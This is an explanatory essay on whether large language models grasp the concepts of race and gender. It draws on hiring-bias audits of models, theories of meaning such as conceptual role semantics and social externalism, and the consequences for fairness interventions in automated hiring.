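# Whether language models grasp race and gender, and what follows for fairness interventions

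## Concepts, social categories and what a language model learns from

A large language model is a computer system that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of human writing. Race and gender come up throughout that writing, and current models can define both, discuss their history and often guess either from a name. But no model has belonged to a race or gender, or experienced the treatment that comes with belonging to one. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system has the concepts of race and gender at all. The question matters in practice because employers and others now use models to help make decisions about people. Some developers try to keep those decisions fair by hiding race and gender from the model, and others by having the model use them to find bias.

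### Two job applications

Suppose an employer gives a model two applications for the same entry-level job. The applicants have the same schools, grades, past jobs, age and gender, and differ only in name. One is called Emily and the other Lakisha, names taken from the title of a 2004 field experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under names distinctive of white or Black Americans. Suppose the model answers "yes" to Emily and "no" to Lakisha.

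Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested this case at scale. They built profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings, using names from the lists that economists had used to test human employers. They told each of fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes to the white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured the Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps could be due to chance once one allows for the number of models tested.

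The 2023 model favoured white names by roughly as much as human employers did. The economists Kline, Rose and Walters tested human employers in a field experiment with some 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. Gao and colleagues put the gap in favour of white names in that experiment at 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and occupation. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 2.1 points.

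These gaps are averages, and the arithmetic behind them matters. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant gets a yes, *c* the number in which only the Black-named applicant does, and *N* the number of all pairs. Then

gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *N*.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, which gives the gap of 2.12 points. In the other 94% of pairs, the two applicants got the same answer. Because *c* offsets *b*, the gap can be near zero even if the names affected some decisions. Every later model had at least 547 split decisions, so even the four models with no clear gap sometimes gave different answers to applicants who differed only in name.

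The model might give a split answer because it links "Lakisha" to Black Americans, and Black Americans to something that bears on the job. But a name is also a string of letters, and the answer might differ because that string tends to occur near certain other words in the training text, without the concept of race playing any part. Names also carry information about education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues point out, and the number of pieces the software splits a name into can affect the result. A difference in treatment is therefore a reason to look for the concept of race, but it does not establish that the model sorted the applicants by race.

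### What training does

The model's resources come from its training. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the process in outline. A language model is a neural network: layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network learns to estimate

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

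the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. Whenever the estimate is off, the training procedure nudges the weights so that the actual next token becomes a little more probable. It does this across websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words in all.

The next word in a novel, a census report or a complaint of discrimination often depends on who the people in it are, so a model predicts better if its weights capture these dependencies, even though nobody labels the text "information about race". The corpus also includes discussions of how names affect hiring. A model given a job application from someone named "Lakisha" may well have been trained on an article about the hiring experiment that used the name.

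This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. Developers then train it further on example prompts and responses. In the last step, called alignment, they train it on responses that people have ranked, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Alignment is a second source from which a model can learn about race and gender, since the rankings can reflect people's judgments about what is acceptable to say of a group. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in alignment explain why the later models in their test no longer favoured white names. Their evidence is only suggestive, because they compared finished models and did not test the training stages separately.

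A trained model turns each token of an input into a long list of numbers, and each layer revises that list based on the surrounding tokens. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. The weights stay the same for every application, but the activations differ between Emily's and Lakisha's. If the model's processing involves race, researchers should be able to find evidence of it in the activations. A pattern in the activations counts as a representation of race only if it carries information about race and the model uses that information.

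A language model is trained to predict tokens, but it does not follow that predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system can do. They are equally wary of inferring too much from correct answers, since a model may have seen the test items in training or exploited a surface regularity that happens to match the correct answer.

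Leading models now take in images and sound as well as text, so a model can process a photograph of an applicant or a recording of her accent. This gives it something like perception, but not the experience of living as a member of a group, which can include being followed around a store by a shop assistant or passed over by an employer for a colleague of another race.

### Concept, content and conception

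Much of the disagreement about models depends on the distinction between a concept's content and a thinker's conception of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "concept" for a mental representation that refers to something in the world and can recur in many different thoughts. A concept's content is what it refers to. A thinker's conception consists of the beliefs, examples and associations they attach to the concept, and it varies a great deal from person to person.

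Two people can share a concept with the same content while holding different conceptions of it. The philosopher Tyler Burge gave the standard illustration in 1979. A man asks his doctor whether he has arthritis in his thigh, and the doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. As a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells it, the man gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with him. His conception of arthritis was thin and partly mistaken, while the doctor's was detailed and correct. Yet on Burge's account they shared the concept, so the man had been wrong about arthritis rather than right about some other ailment he had made up. That is why the doctor could correct him. Philosophers have since applied the distinction between concepts and conceptions to chatbots.

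Conceptions can include stereotypes, mental images and feelings as well as textbook facts. If this is right, a person who believes many falsehoods about Black Americans can still be thinking about Black Americans, which is partly why the falsehoods are objectionable. The same reasoning would apply to a model that had absorbed stereotypes from its training text. Its errors would be flaws in its conception, and we would need a further argument to conclude that it lacked the concept.

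What it takes to have a concept depends partly on what concepts are. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) sets out three main options. If concepts are mental representations, we have to ask what goes on inside the thinker to determine whether it has one. If they are abilities, having the concept of a cat may simply mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them, so tests of behaviour bear directly on whether a thinker has the concept. Other philosophers take concepts to be abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words, which thinkers "grasp", but critics complain that this metaphor needs explaining.

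Fodor argued in *Having Concepts* (2004) that to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs *as such*. He rejected the view that having a concept consists in sorting and inferring. Being able to think about Granny's favourite animals doesn't show that someone has the concept of a dog, even if dogs are her favourite animals. The hiring case raises a similar difficulty, whether or not Fodor's theory is right. A system might separate every Emily from every Lakisha by using something that merely coincides with race on that list of names. A concept of race has to let its owner sort, reason and talk about races as races, and the rival positions differ over what that requires.

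### Race and gender as social categories

A social category is a grouping of people that depends at least partly on how people classify one another and what follows from the classification. Race seems to be one. The philosopher Michael Root observes that a person whom Americans class as Black would likely not count as Black in Brazil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race*, philosophers and scientists agree in rejecting the older doctrine that races have inherited biological essences that explain how their members behave. Philosophers still disagree about whether races exist and what they are. Sceptics such as Naomi Zack conclude that there are no races. Constructivists reply that societies have made races real by sorting people into them. The constructivist Sally Haslanger defines races as groups that are privileged or subordinated because of supposed signs of ancestry.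 Chike Jeffers, another constructivist, gives culture a larger role, so that races could outlast racism. Population naturalists think that some human populations, with blurred edges, may differ enough biologically to count as races. Joshua Glasgow takes races to be large groups distinguished by visible traits, and denies that such groups are either biologically or socially real.

Each of these positions gives the concept of race a different content, so the dispute affects what a model would have to get right. On the sceptic's view, the concept may refer to nothing, but people could still have it. Kalewold (2024) notes in *Metaphysics of Race* that if the sceptics are right, race is scarcely better founded than "witch" or "werewolf", and people plainly have those concepts. If Root is right, a model that applied American categories everywhere would make mistakes in Brazil.

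According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender*, many feminist philosophers use "sex" for biological features and "gender" for social ones, such as role, position or identity, but most ordinary speakers use the words interchangeably. A language model's training text therefore contains "woman" in both senses, often with no sign of which one the writer intends. Philosophers who regard gender as social also disagree about what makes it so. Kate Millett pointed to traits that children learn, and Catharine MacKinnon to a hierarchy of sexual dominance. Elizabeth Spelman objected that no single experience unites all women, because race and class change what it is to be a woman. If she is right, a thinker cannot fully understand gender and race as separate topics.

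### Three questions about one model

People who ask whether the model that turned Lakisha down "understands race" may have any of three questions in mind.

Keita and colleagues provide some evidence on whether language models have the concept of race. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, without changing work history, education or skills. The versions differed in name, honorific and pronouns, in a line about affiliations and languages, and in a few descriptive phrases. On a sample of 504 versions, four models named the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers when the applicant was Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic. The figure was 48% for Native American versions and 8% for white versions, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. The white versions probably scored low because they carried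 weaker signals, such as an alumni network and local volunteering. Naming a group from cues is a kind of sorting, and philosophers dispute whether it amounts to a grasp of race as such.

Whether the model knows what it is like to belong to a group is a separate question. Lived experience is first-hand knowledge of being classed and treated as a member of a group, and a model has none of its own. A real Lakisha, for example, might know how it feels to wonder after each rejection whether her name was the reason.

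Or people may be asking whether the model used the category in this decision, which it may not do even if it recognizes the category. The models in the résumé study could name most groups almost perfectly, but the differences in their salary estimates for those groups were less consistent from model to model than the gap between men and women. All five models in the main experiment gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether they played a regular recruiter or a senior expert. Part of that gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives like "decisive" and the female ones adjectives like "empathetic". When both versions had the same descriptions, the male name, honorific and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the regular recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior expert.

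The answers can differ, both in people and in simple machines. A rheumatologist may understand arthritis thoroughly without ever having had a stiff joint. A manager who covers the names on job applications has the concept of race and is trying not to use it. A crude filter that discards any application with a name on a list can disadvantage Black applicants without having any concepts. Some philosophers would still resist a clean separation because they think having certain concepts requires some kind of experience.

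A model is biased if it systematically treats or describes people differently according to their social group, or cues to it, in a way the task does not justify. A fairness intervention is any change to a model, its input or the use of its output that aims to reduce bias, such as deleting names or altering activations. People disagree about what a task justifies. Gao and colleagues hold that a screening tool fails to treat people equally if it favours either group. By that standard, the later model that favoured Black names by 3.01 points did worse than the 2023 model that favoured white names by 2.12. Someone who thinks hiring should make up for discrimination elsewhere could rank the two models the other way round.

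## The view that text is enough to grasp race and gender

Societies make race and gender partly by talking and writing about them. A system trained on what a society writes might therefore have all it needs to grasp them, even without a body or a place in that society. In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) defend the boldest version of this view. Their main example is morality, but they claim models already grasp gender and race "in concept" too, and they draw conclusions about how developers should make models fair.

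### Signs, objects and concepts

Pock and colleagues start from a theory of meaning that covers people, animals and machines. On this theory, meaning arises when one experience, the sign, picks out another, its object. A loud noise is a sign of danger to an animal, and a name is a sign of a person to someone who knows the language. The object need not exist in the outside world. "Hamlet" has an object, although there was no such prince, because the name calls up certain experiences in people who know the play.

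Signs pick out objects only within a context, an arrangement outside the individual. The context is evolved biology for the frightened animal and the conventions of a language for the speaker. A concept is a context that an individual has absorbed. In a slide presentation of the paper, Pock and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I have a date", which can be about a fruit, a romance or a day in the calendar, depending on which concept the listener applies. They also use the American phrase "states' rights", which picks out a legal theory and, for listeners who have the concept of resistance to desegregation, fear and indignation as well.

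Pock and colleagues hold that a concept is nothing more than a network of connections. A person who has never seen a table at first grasps only that something is there. Her experience becomes fuller as she connects it with meals, wood, chairs and the word "table". On this view, the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies fairness. A child acquires it by learning how people expect one another to behave and that effort deserves a reward. When she shouts "That's unfair!", she draws on this whole network of connections. The concept of race would develop in the same way, as a child connects words like "Black" and "white" with faces, families, neighbourhoods, overheard remarks and lessons about slavery.

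### From society to text to model

People also put their concepts back into the world when they speak, write and make things. Pock and colleagues treat a society as if it were a single thinker that accumulates all these contributions. They call this thinker the social totality and regard it as a useful abstraction that nobody has to believe exists. Race, gender and fairness are among its objects. Because it includes everyone's point of view, it contains many contradictions. The social totality of the United States, for instance, contains both the doctrine that races are biological types and the reply that people invented them.

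Classifying people can also change them, and those changes can then alter the classification. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) gives the example of multiple personality. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who seemed to have two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities had become a standard symptom. A census category could work similarly if people organised under its name and then campaigned for officials to redraw it.

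Pock and colleagues use Hacking's looping effect to explain how a social category comes to have material effects, which then shape what the next generation learns. But Hacking warned against thinking that names do this on their own. His account has five interacting parts: the classification, the people, the institutions, the experts and the body of knowledge. For example, clinics, television talk shows and weekend courses for therapists helped to make multiple personality a way to live. Text can record such a process, but much of it happens outside text, and it continues after a model's training has ended.

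In the theory's account of how language models are trained, the sign is the text so far and the object is the next token. Each weight update ties signs to objects a little more closely, and the network gradually forms clusters of related features, which Pock and colleagues take to be the model's concepts. A large corpus contains a society's categories, their history and the disputes about them, so a model trained on it should become a "microcosm" of the social totality. On this view, a model can acquire the concept of race in much the way a society holds it, without belonging to a race.

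### Bodies and the language of gender

Pock and colleagues see a model's lack of a body as an advantage, though critics often count it against the model. They argue that the social totality consists of what people manage to communicate, and that communication favours experiences that speaker and listener share. A body gives its owner one particular set of experiences, so they conclude that having no body is "almost required" for a system that is supposed to learn what a whole society means by a word.

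Even if any single person sees race from only one position, a model may not capture all of those positions. A process that favours what everyone shares could filter out experiences that are common within a group but not across society. The best reply is that members of the group have written about these experiences, so a model can learn about them from text. The argument then depends on how much of that writing the corpus contains.

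Pock and colleagues add a separate argument for gender. Many people now think it wrong, or at least harmful, to infer someone's gender from their looks or behaviour, because this is how misgendering happens. What a person says about their gender should take priority over how they appear. Pock and colleagues therefore write that "Text is the root of truth for gender," which would mean that a system trained on language learns about gender from the right source. They similarly explain that automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to a photograph of a face, does harm because it tries to determine from an image what only language can settle. As a sign that models had begun to understand gender, they mention translations that preserve the ambiguity of a gender-neutral pronoun by rendering it as "his/her".

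### What they conclude about fairness

If the argument works, a base model already has many value systems because its corpus does. Developers who align the model would then be removing some of these and leaving their own particular values. Pock and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might be pluralistic. Developers can build in several approved values, each with one fixed meaning, or they can keep the disagreement inside each value, so that the model's concept of fairness includes both the view that employers should ignore race and the view that they should correct for past discrimination. Pock and colleagues prefer the second and think base models already come close to it.

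Pock and colleagues accept that some alignment is necessary for practical purposes. They prefer Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which developers write a list of principles and the model uses it to criticise and revise its own answers. This also narrows the model's values, but the list can take any form, and the method draws on the model's existing understanding of the principles. Training on human rankings, by contrast, can bring in the raters' political biases without anyone stating them. They ask developers to be explicit about which values they are imposing and why.

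Some evidence suggests that alignment narrows a model's values. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) describes a test in which most models were undecided about morally ambiguous cases, but four large commercial models with extensive training on human preferences were confident and had similar preferences. Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of alignment, but the result is consistent with what Pock and colleagues would expect.

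Other findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that base models hold many conflicting value systems. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), which Moore co-wrote, found that base models generally answered more consistently than fine-tuned ones, though one might expect conflicting values to make them waver more. Perhaps each prompt brings out one value system at a time. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. That would be a kind of pluralism, but a model could give each audience the values that audience expects without relating those values to one another, and base models seemed worth preserving because their values conflicted.

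### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, make a more modest case. Critics say that a system trained only on text cannot mean anything because it has no contact with the things that words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference cannot be what fixes meaning in general. "Justice" and "wit" have meanings but no obvious referents. Even with "postage stamp", people can recognise examples they never considered when learning the word, such as stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that ants make out of pheromones. These examples share a role, in that someone pays for the thing and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered.

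Philosophers call this view conceptual role semantics. A concept has its meaning because of how it connects to other concepts in a thinker's reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill borrow an illustration from the physics equation

*f* = *m* · *a*,

where *f* is force, *m* is mass and *a* is acceleration. Few people can say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can think about both by knowing how the three quantities relate.

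The view that text is enough fits race rather well. Philosophers who disagree about what race is can still argue with one another because they all connect it with ancestry, appearance, slavery, segregation and the census. The word "race" would have these connections even if it referred to nothing, and a model could learn them from text.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal conceptual roles because people's use of concepts produced it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity caused them. Text preserves only part of how people use concepts, but that part may be enough. In support, they cite a 1980 result by Packard and others showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a single series of measurements.

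Piantadosi and Hill do not say that models have human concepts in full. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others, and they expect that perception and the ability to act would make a model's concepts richer. They also think that grasp comes in degrees. People's concept of water became richer when they learned that water is H₂O, but "water" had meant something before. (Piantadosi and Hill discuss the complaint that models have no intentions separately.)

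Piantadosi and Hill disagree with Pock and colleagues about what counts as evidence. They think nobody can tell what a system means from its training data or architecture, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Pock and colleagues reason mostly from the corpus, arguing that because it contains the society's concepts, the model does too. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, that inference needs evidence from the model's internal states.

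*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that conceptual role semantics fits logical words best. A few rules of inference may fully capture the meaning of "and", but nobody has a comparable list for "woman". *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the roles of human concepts rest on sensory experience and shared norms, so copying the pattern of the roles would not copy the meaning. Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, since they already hold that perception enriches a role. The remaining dispute is whether a role without perception is a thinner concept of race or no concept of race at all.

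### What predicting words produces

Piantadosi and Hill regard it as an empirical question whether predicting text leads a model to the right roles. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to answer it in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They used only base models, so that alignment could not explain the results. They ran most of their tests on LLaMA3-70B, an open model that Meta trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

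The task was a reverse dictionary. The model saw descriptions paired with the matching words, then had to supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". It gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24. To check whether the model was just copying, Xu and colleagues put the target description among the examples with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it moved towards the right word.

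They then recorded the model's activations just before it answered, for concepts drawn from a set of 1,854 everyday objects. If *h*ᵢ is the list of activations for concept *i*, the similarities

*M*ᵢⱼ = similarity(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)

make up a table in which each row records how one concept stands to all the others. This is a rough numerical version of conceptual role. The table stayed much the same whatever examples the model had seen. With 24 examples, it correlated at 0.97 with the table for 120 examples.

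The structure also resembled the human one. In one experiment, people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The table predicted their choices 52.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and because people disagree, no method could get much above 68%. A simple procedure that used the same activations sorted objects into categories such as animals and food with 90.6% accuracy. On scales such as the size or danger of animals, the model's ratings had a median correlation of 0.82 with people's. The activations also predicted some of the brain activity of three people looking at pictures of the objects.

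These results support Piantadosi and Hill's view for concepts of objects. Xu and colleagues also ran the naming task on some 21,000 words of all kinds, but they leave a fuller study of abstract concepts to future work and report no separate results for race or gender. They add that models do not necessarily use these representations when producing ordinary text, so a model could have a well-organised concept and still judge a job application by a cruder association.

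Research on moral concepts is closer to the case of race and gender. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked for six moral categories, including care and fairness, in the activations of open models. The categories overlapped but did not merge into a single signal for "moral". When two of them conflicted in a dilemma, the activations combined parts of both with something specific to the conflict. This is roughly what one would expect if models retain moral disagreements, as Pock and colleagues believe. But on stereotypes, models may be less like people. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) found no stable relationship in models between how knowledge is organised and how biased the associations are. It concludes that models' semantic representations differ in nature from human ones.

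### Is the definition too broad?

Pock and colleagues define meaning so that any system with sign-object relations has it. A language model easily meets this definition, but the crude filter that rejects applications by name seems to meet it too. The filter takes in a name, which serves as a sign, and links it to an outcome, rejection. If the tokens that a model processes count as its experiences, it is hard to see why the filter's strings of letters should not count as experiences too. If the definition covers the filter, an employer can't use it to determine whether the model grasps race.

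This view will not persuade people with a stricter theory of meaning either. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), whether a text-trained model's representations have meaning depends on the theory. If meaning is only reference, they are meaningless unless something connects them to the world indirectly. If meaning also includes what the logician Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way a word presents its referent, they may have some meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that theories which tie meaning to the outside world base it on action and social participation, which predicting text does not supply.

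In an appendix, Pock and colleagues argue that their definition replaces a question people cannot agree on, whether models have mental states, with one they can investigate. Their answer to the complaint that people merely read meaning into a model's output is that one could say the same about other human beings, but this does not deal with the filter. A better answer would be that grasp comes in degrees. The filter connects a name to only one outcome, whereas a model may connect "Lakisha" to Black Americans, and Black Americans to emancipation, redlining, gospel music and the law on employment discrimination. That answer is sensible, but to give it they would have to concede that the definition only tells researchers what to look for.

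The definition also makes a concept the sum of its connections, which is close to what philosophers usually call a conception. Burge's arthritis patient would then not have shared a concept with his doctor, and a model full of stereotypes would have a different concept of race from the people who correct it. A defender can reply that two networks of connections need only be similar enough, as they were for the concept of water before and after chemistry. A defender can also say that thinkers share a concept by deferring to their community about its meaning, but then sharing a concept depends partly on something other than its connections.

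### From gender to race

The claim that text is the ultimate source of truth about gender depends on giving people authority over their own gender. Few people give individuals the same authority over their race. When Rachel Dolezal, an American activist with white parents, described herself as Black, many people who accepted transgender people's accounts of themselves rejected hers. In the United States, others usually assign a person's race based on looks and descent. If text has this status because people use it to describe their own gender, the argument does not extend to race.

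It is not secure for gender either. On Haslanger's account, being a white woman means occupying a social position because of how other people interpret one's body and appearance, so both race and gender depend on how others see a person. Readers also attach gender to bodies when nobody has declared one. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, collected ratings from 304 people in the United States for 316 descriptions such as "a chiseled jawline". For 53% of the descriptions, the raters linked the feature significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. Sixteen language models partly reproduced the pattern, and the closest, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings.

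A corpus is also different from a person's own account of herself. Suppose that only Emily can say what gender she is. A model trained on trillions of words still lacks that information until she provides it. At most, it could have learned from the corpus that she is the person to ask.

That may be all Pock and colleagues need. Grasping gender "in concept" means knowing how the category works, and they do not claim that a model can tell who belongs to it. This argument does extend to race, because people have written down how race works as well. American state laws once specified how much African ancestry made someone Black, and court records, memoirs and novels describe how people applied such rules or escaped them. A model can learn from these texts that Americans ascribe race by looks and descent, just as a blind historian can.

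But text is then only evidence of a practice that goes on largely outside it, rather than what settles the truth about race, and it may be weaker evidence for some features of the practice than for others. Xu and colleagues found that the model differed most from people where their judgments of objects depended on colour and texture. People ascribe race partly by skin colour and hair texture. A result about objects may not carry over to people, and current models also learn from images. Still, a model trained only on text might be better at stating the rules for ascribing race than at applying them to a face.

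### Is a corpus a fair model of a society?

Once text is treated only as evidence, it matters a great deal whose text it is. Pock and colleagues hold that models grasp morality "provided that they faithfully represent the social totality". A model may fail to do this, they say, because its data is unrepresentative or too scarce, or because it doesn't reflect the data it has. Cultures with strong oral traditions that never reached the digital record get lost among the other voices. Models are also less accurate about minorities, which worsens existing inequalities. Pock and colleagues call this "certainly grounds for alignment", so their preference for base models has limits.

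A corpus can also distort by mixing periods, so that the older use of "man" to mean all human beings appears alongside current usage. If writers mention a character's race mainly when the character is not white, a model may learn that white people have no race worth mentioning. Models can also exaggerate the opinions they absorb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models agree closely with people's average preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but apply them almost without exception, whereas people's preferences are graded. It also warns that agreement with a Western, English-speaking consensus is not competence across cultures.

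Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, measured something similar for single words. He asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the first three words that came to mind for each of 25 sensitive terms, 20 times per term, and compared the replies with those of people in a large word-association study. For "gender", the model's replies differed from a person's about as much, on average, as two people's replies differed from each other. But across all 25 terms, the model's replies varied much less than people's. The distances between pairs of answers had about 3.4 times as large a spread among people. A microcosm of society should contain its disagreements as well as its typical opinion. The test covered only one model, which had been aligned. Durstewitz suggests that training on human preferences may have reduced the variety, as Pock and colleagues would predict, but only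 a comparison with the base model could confirm this.

The best reply defenders of this view have to the charge of unfair data is that the society the models represent is itself unfair. Some groups have always had more power than others to publish and to decide what words mean, and Pock and colleagues describe the social totality itself as unjust. A model that gives most weight to the dominant idea of race has therefore captured something true about that society. This answers the charge that the model misrepresents society, but it does not show that the model has learned what less powerful groups mean by the same words, which a fairness intervention may need.

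How much is missing differs from group to group. Black Americans have written about race for more than two centuries, in slave narratives, newspapers, novels and scholarship, and a model trained on that writing can draw on much of their perspective. Where a community has passed on its understanding of itself mostly by speech, much of what a model can learn about it comes from the writing of missionaries, officials and anthropologists.

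## The view that models share the concepts by deferring to human speakers

Social externalism, which Burge and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, holds that the meanings of a community's words help to fix what each member's concepts refer to, even if the member understands the words badly. Burge's patient had false beliefs about arthritis, but they were still beliefs about arthritis. If the theory extends to language models, a model could have the concepts of race and gender because the people it learned from have them. Even if a model has learned about some community mostly from missionaries and officials, its beliefs may be limited and partly false but can still be about the people in that community.

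### How people borrow concepts

In the second half of his argument, Burge imagines the same man, with the same body and personal history, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh as well as the joints. There the man may well be right when he says he has arthritis in his thigh. Nothing inside him has changed, so the difference in what he is thinking about has to come from how the people around him use the word.

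Putnam made a similar point about trees. As Mandelkern and Linzen explain in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), many English speakers know nothing that would distinguish an elm from a beech. If one of these speakers points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has still said something false. On Putnam's account, this is because ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever tree experts use it for, a practice philosophers call deference.

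O'Madagain's *Outsourcing Concepts* gives several reasons to doubt that deference is a thought about words. On that view, someone who believes that narcolepsy is a disease of the nose has in mind "whatever the experts mean by 'narcolepsy'". But a young child can believe that electricity is dangerous before she has any idea of what meaning is, and Burge noted that adults may insist they were not thinking about labels. So a model would not need explicit thoughts about experts to defer to them.

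But deference requires some understanding. O'Madagain imagines hearing from a neighbour that artichokes cure arthritis. If he knows only that an artichoke is a vegetable, he can still go to the grocer and ask for one. If the neighbour says it in Uzbek, which he does not speak, he can believe that whatever she said is true, but he won't know to go to the grocer. A language model is closer to the first case, since it has plenty of information connecting "race" to other words.

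### Butlin's argument

In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin applied social externalism to machines, asking whether a system that takes in and produces only text could share the concepts needed to understand human language. He first required that the system be able to represent things outside language, a condition that deference alone cannot satisfy.

Butlin adopts a theory on which what an internal state represents depends on its function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) gives an example from biology. If some brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, the same activity in a living frog has the function of carrying that information, and so it represents flies. Butlin's own example is a medical chatbot that asks about symptoms and recommends what to do. It succeeds only if its diagnoses are right, so it probably needs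 internal states that track rashes and swellings.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, only to continue text. Its job is to produce likely words, so on Butlin's view it needs to represent the word "skin" but doesn't need to represent skin itself. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test correctly, but Butlin replied that it could have done so by representing which sentences are common, since likely sentences tend to match the facts. People could also use GPT-3 for practical tasks, but he argued that a use gives a system's parts a new function only if it influenced how the system was made.

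Butlin's next condition is that the representations be conceptual, and his test is the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint. It holds that a thinker who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. For example, anyone who can think that the surgeon is a man and the nurse is a woman must also be able to think that the surgeon is a woman and the nurse is a man. A system that could apply "woman" to nurses but never to surgeons would associate the two words without having the concept of a woman.

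The philosopher Elisabeth Camp points out that a system can meet this constraint more or less fully. At a minimum, it would form the new thought if prompted, for example by a sentence about a female surgeon. It meets the constraint more fully if it can form the thought unprompted and use it. A model screening the surgeon's application would do this if it considered, unasked, whether it would have judged a man with the same record differently. Butlin expected future chatbots to have this ability, because a medical chatbot has to come up with hypotheses the patient has not mentioned, such as shingles.

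Deference is meant to explain how the system's concepts could be the same as ours. Butlin imagines a chatbot that has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin. A user has a rash from drawing on herself with a marker pen, the chatbot calls the drawing a tattoo, and she corrects it. If the chatbot then changes how it applies both the word and the concept, it is deferring to human usage and has our concept of a tattoo. Butlin adds that deference may not be the only way to share a concept. On another theory, a concept refers to whatever it reliably tracks, and a chatbot's symbol for headaches would track headaches because users report them.

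Social externalism allows a speaker to have a concept they understand incompletely, and Butlin classes a chatbot that has never had a headache as such a case. Its understanding would be incomplete in the opposite way from that of Burge's patient, who had the pain but lacked the textbook knowledge. Butlin mentions the athlete Zion Clark, who was born without legs and can certainly understand a sentence about kicking a penalty. By the same reasoning, a model could have the concept of race without ever experiencing discrimination, such as being followed around a store, though that experience might add to its understanding.

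Butlin's conditions also exclude the filter that rejects job applications by name, which Pock and colleagues' broad definition of meaning seemed to include. The filter cannot recombine anything, and giving it an explanation of race would not change how it treats a name.

### Where today's models fall

Butlin wrote before ChatGPT existed, so applying his test to current models is an inference. He contrasted a pure text predictor with a chatbot built for a task, and the models most people now use have features of both. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), for example, the later training aimed to make the model an assistant whose behaviour fits a written constitution. Developers of reasoning models often also reward correct answers, using a program that marks each answer right or wrong. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls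 this the dominant approach to the later training of such models.

If the later stages of training shape a model's internal states, its functions are no longer purely linguistic, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with fewer falsehoods. Training then strengthens whatever internal states make true answers more likely, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. By Butlin's test, such a model seems to belong with the chatbots.

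Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed internal states that tracked the board. When researchers edited those states to flip a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to match. But Othello has fixed pieces and strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect training on ordinary text to produce similar results only in limited domains.

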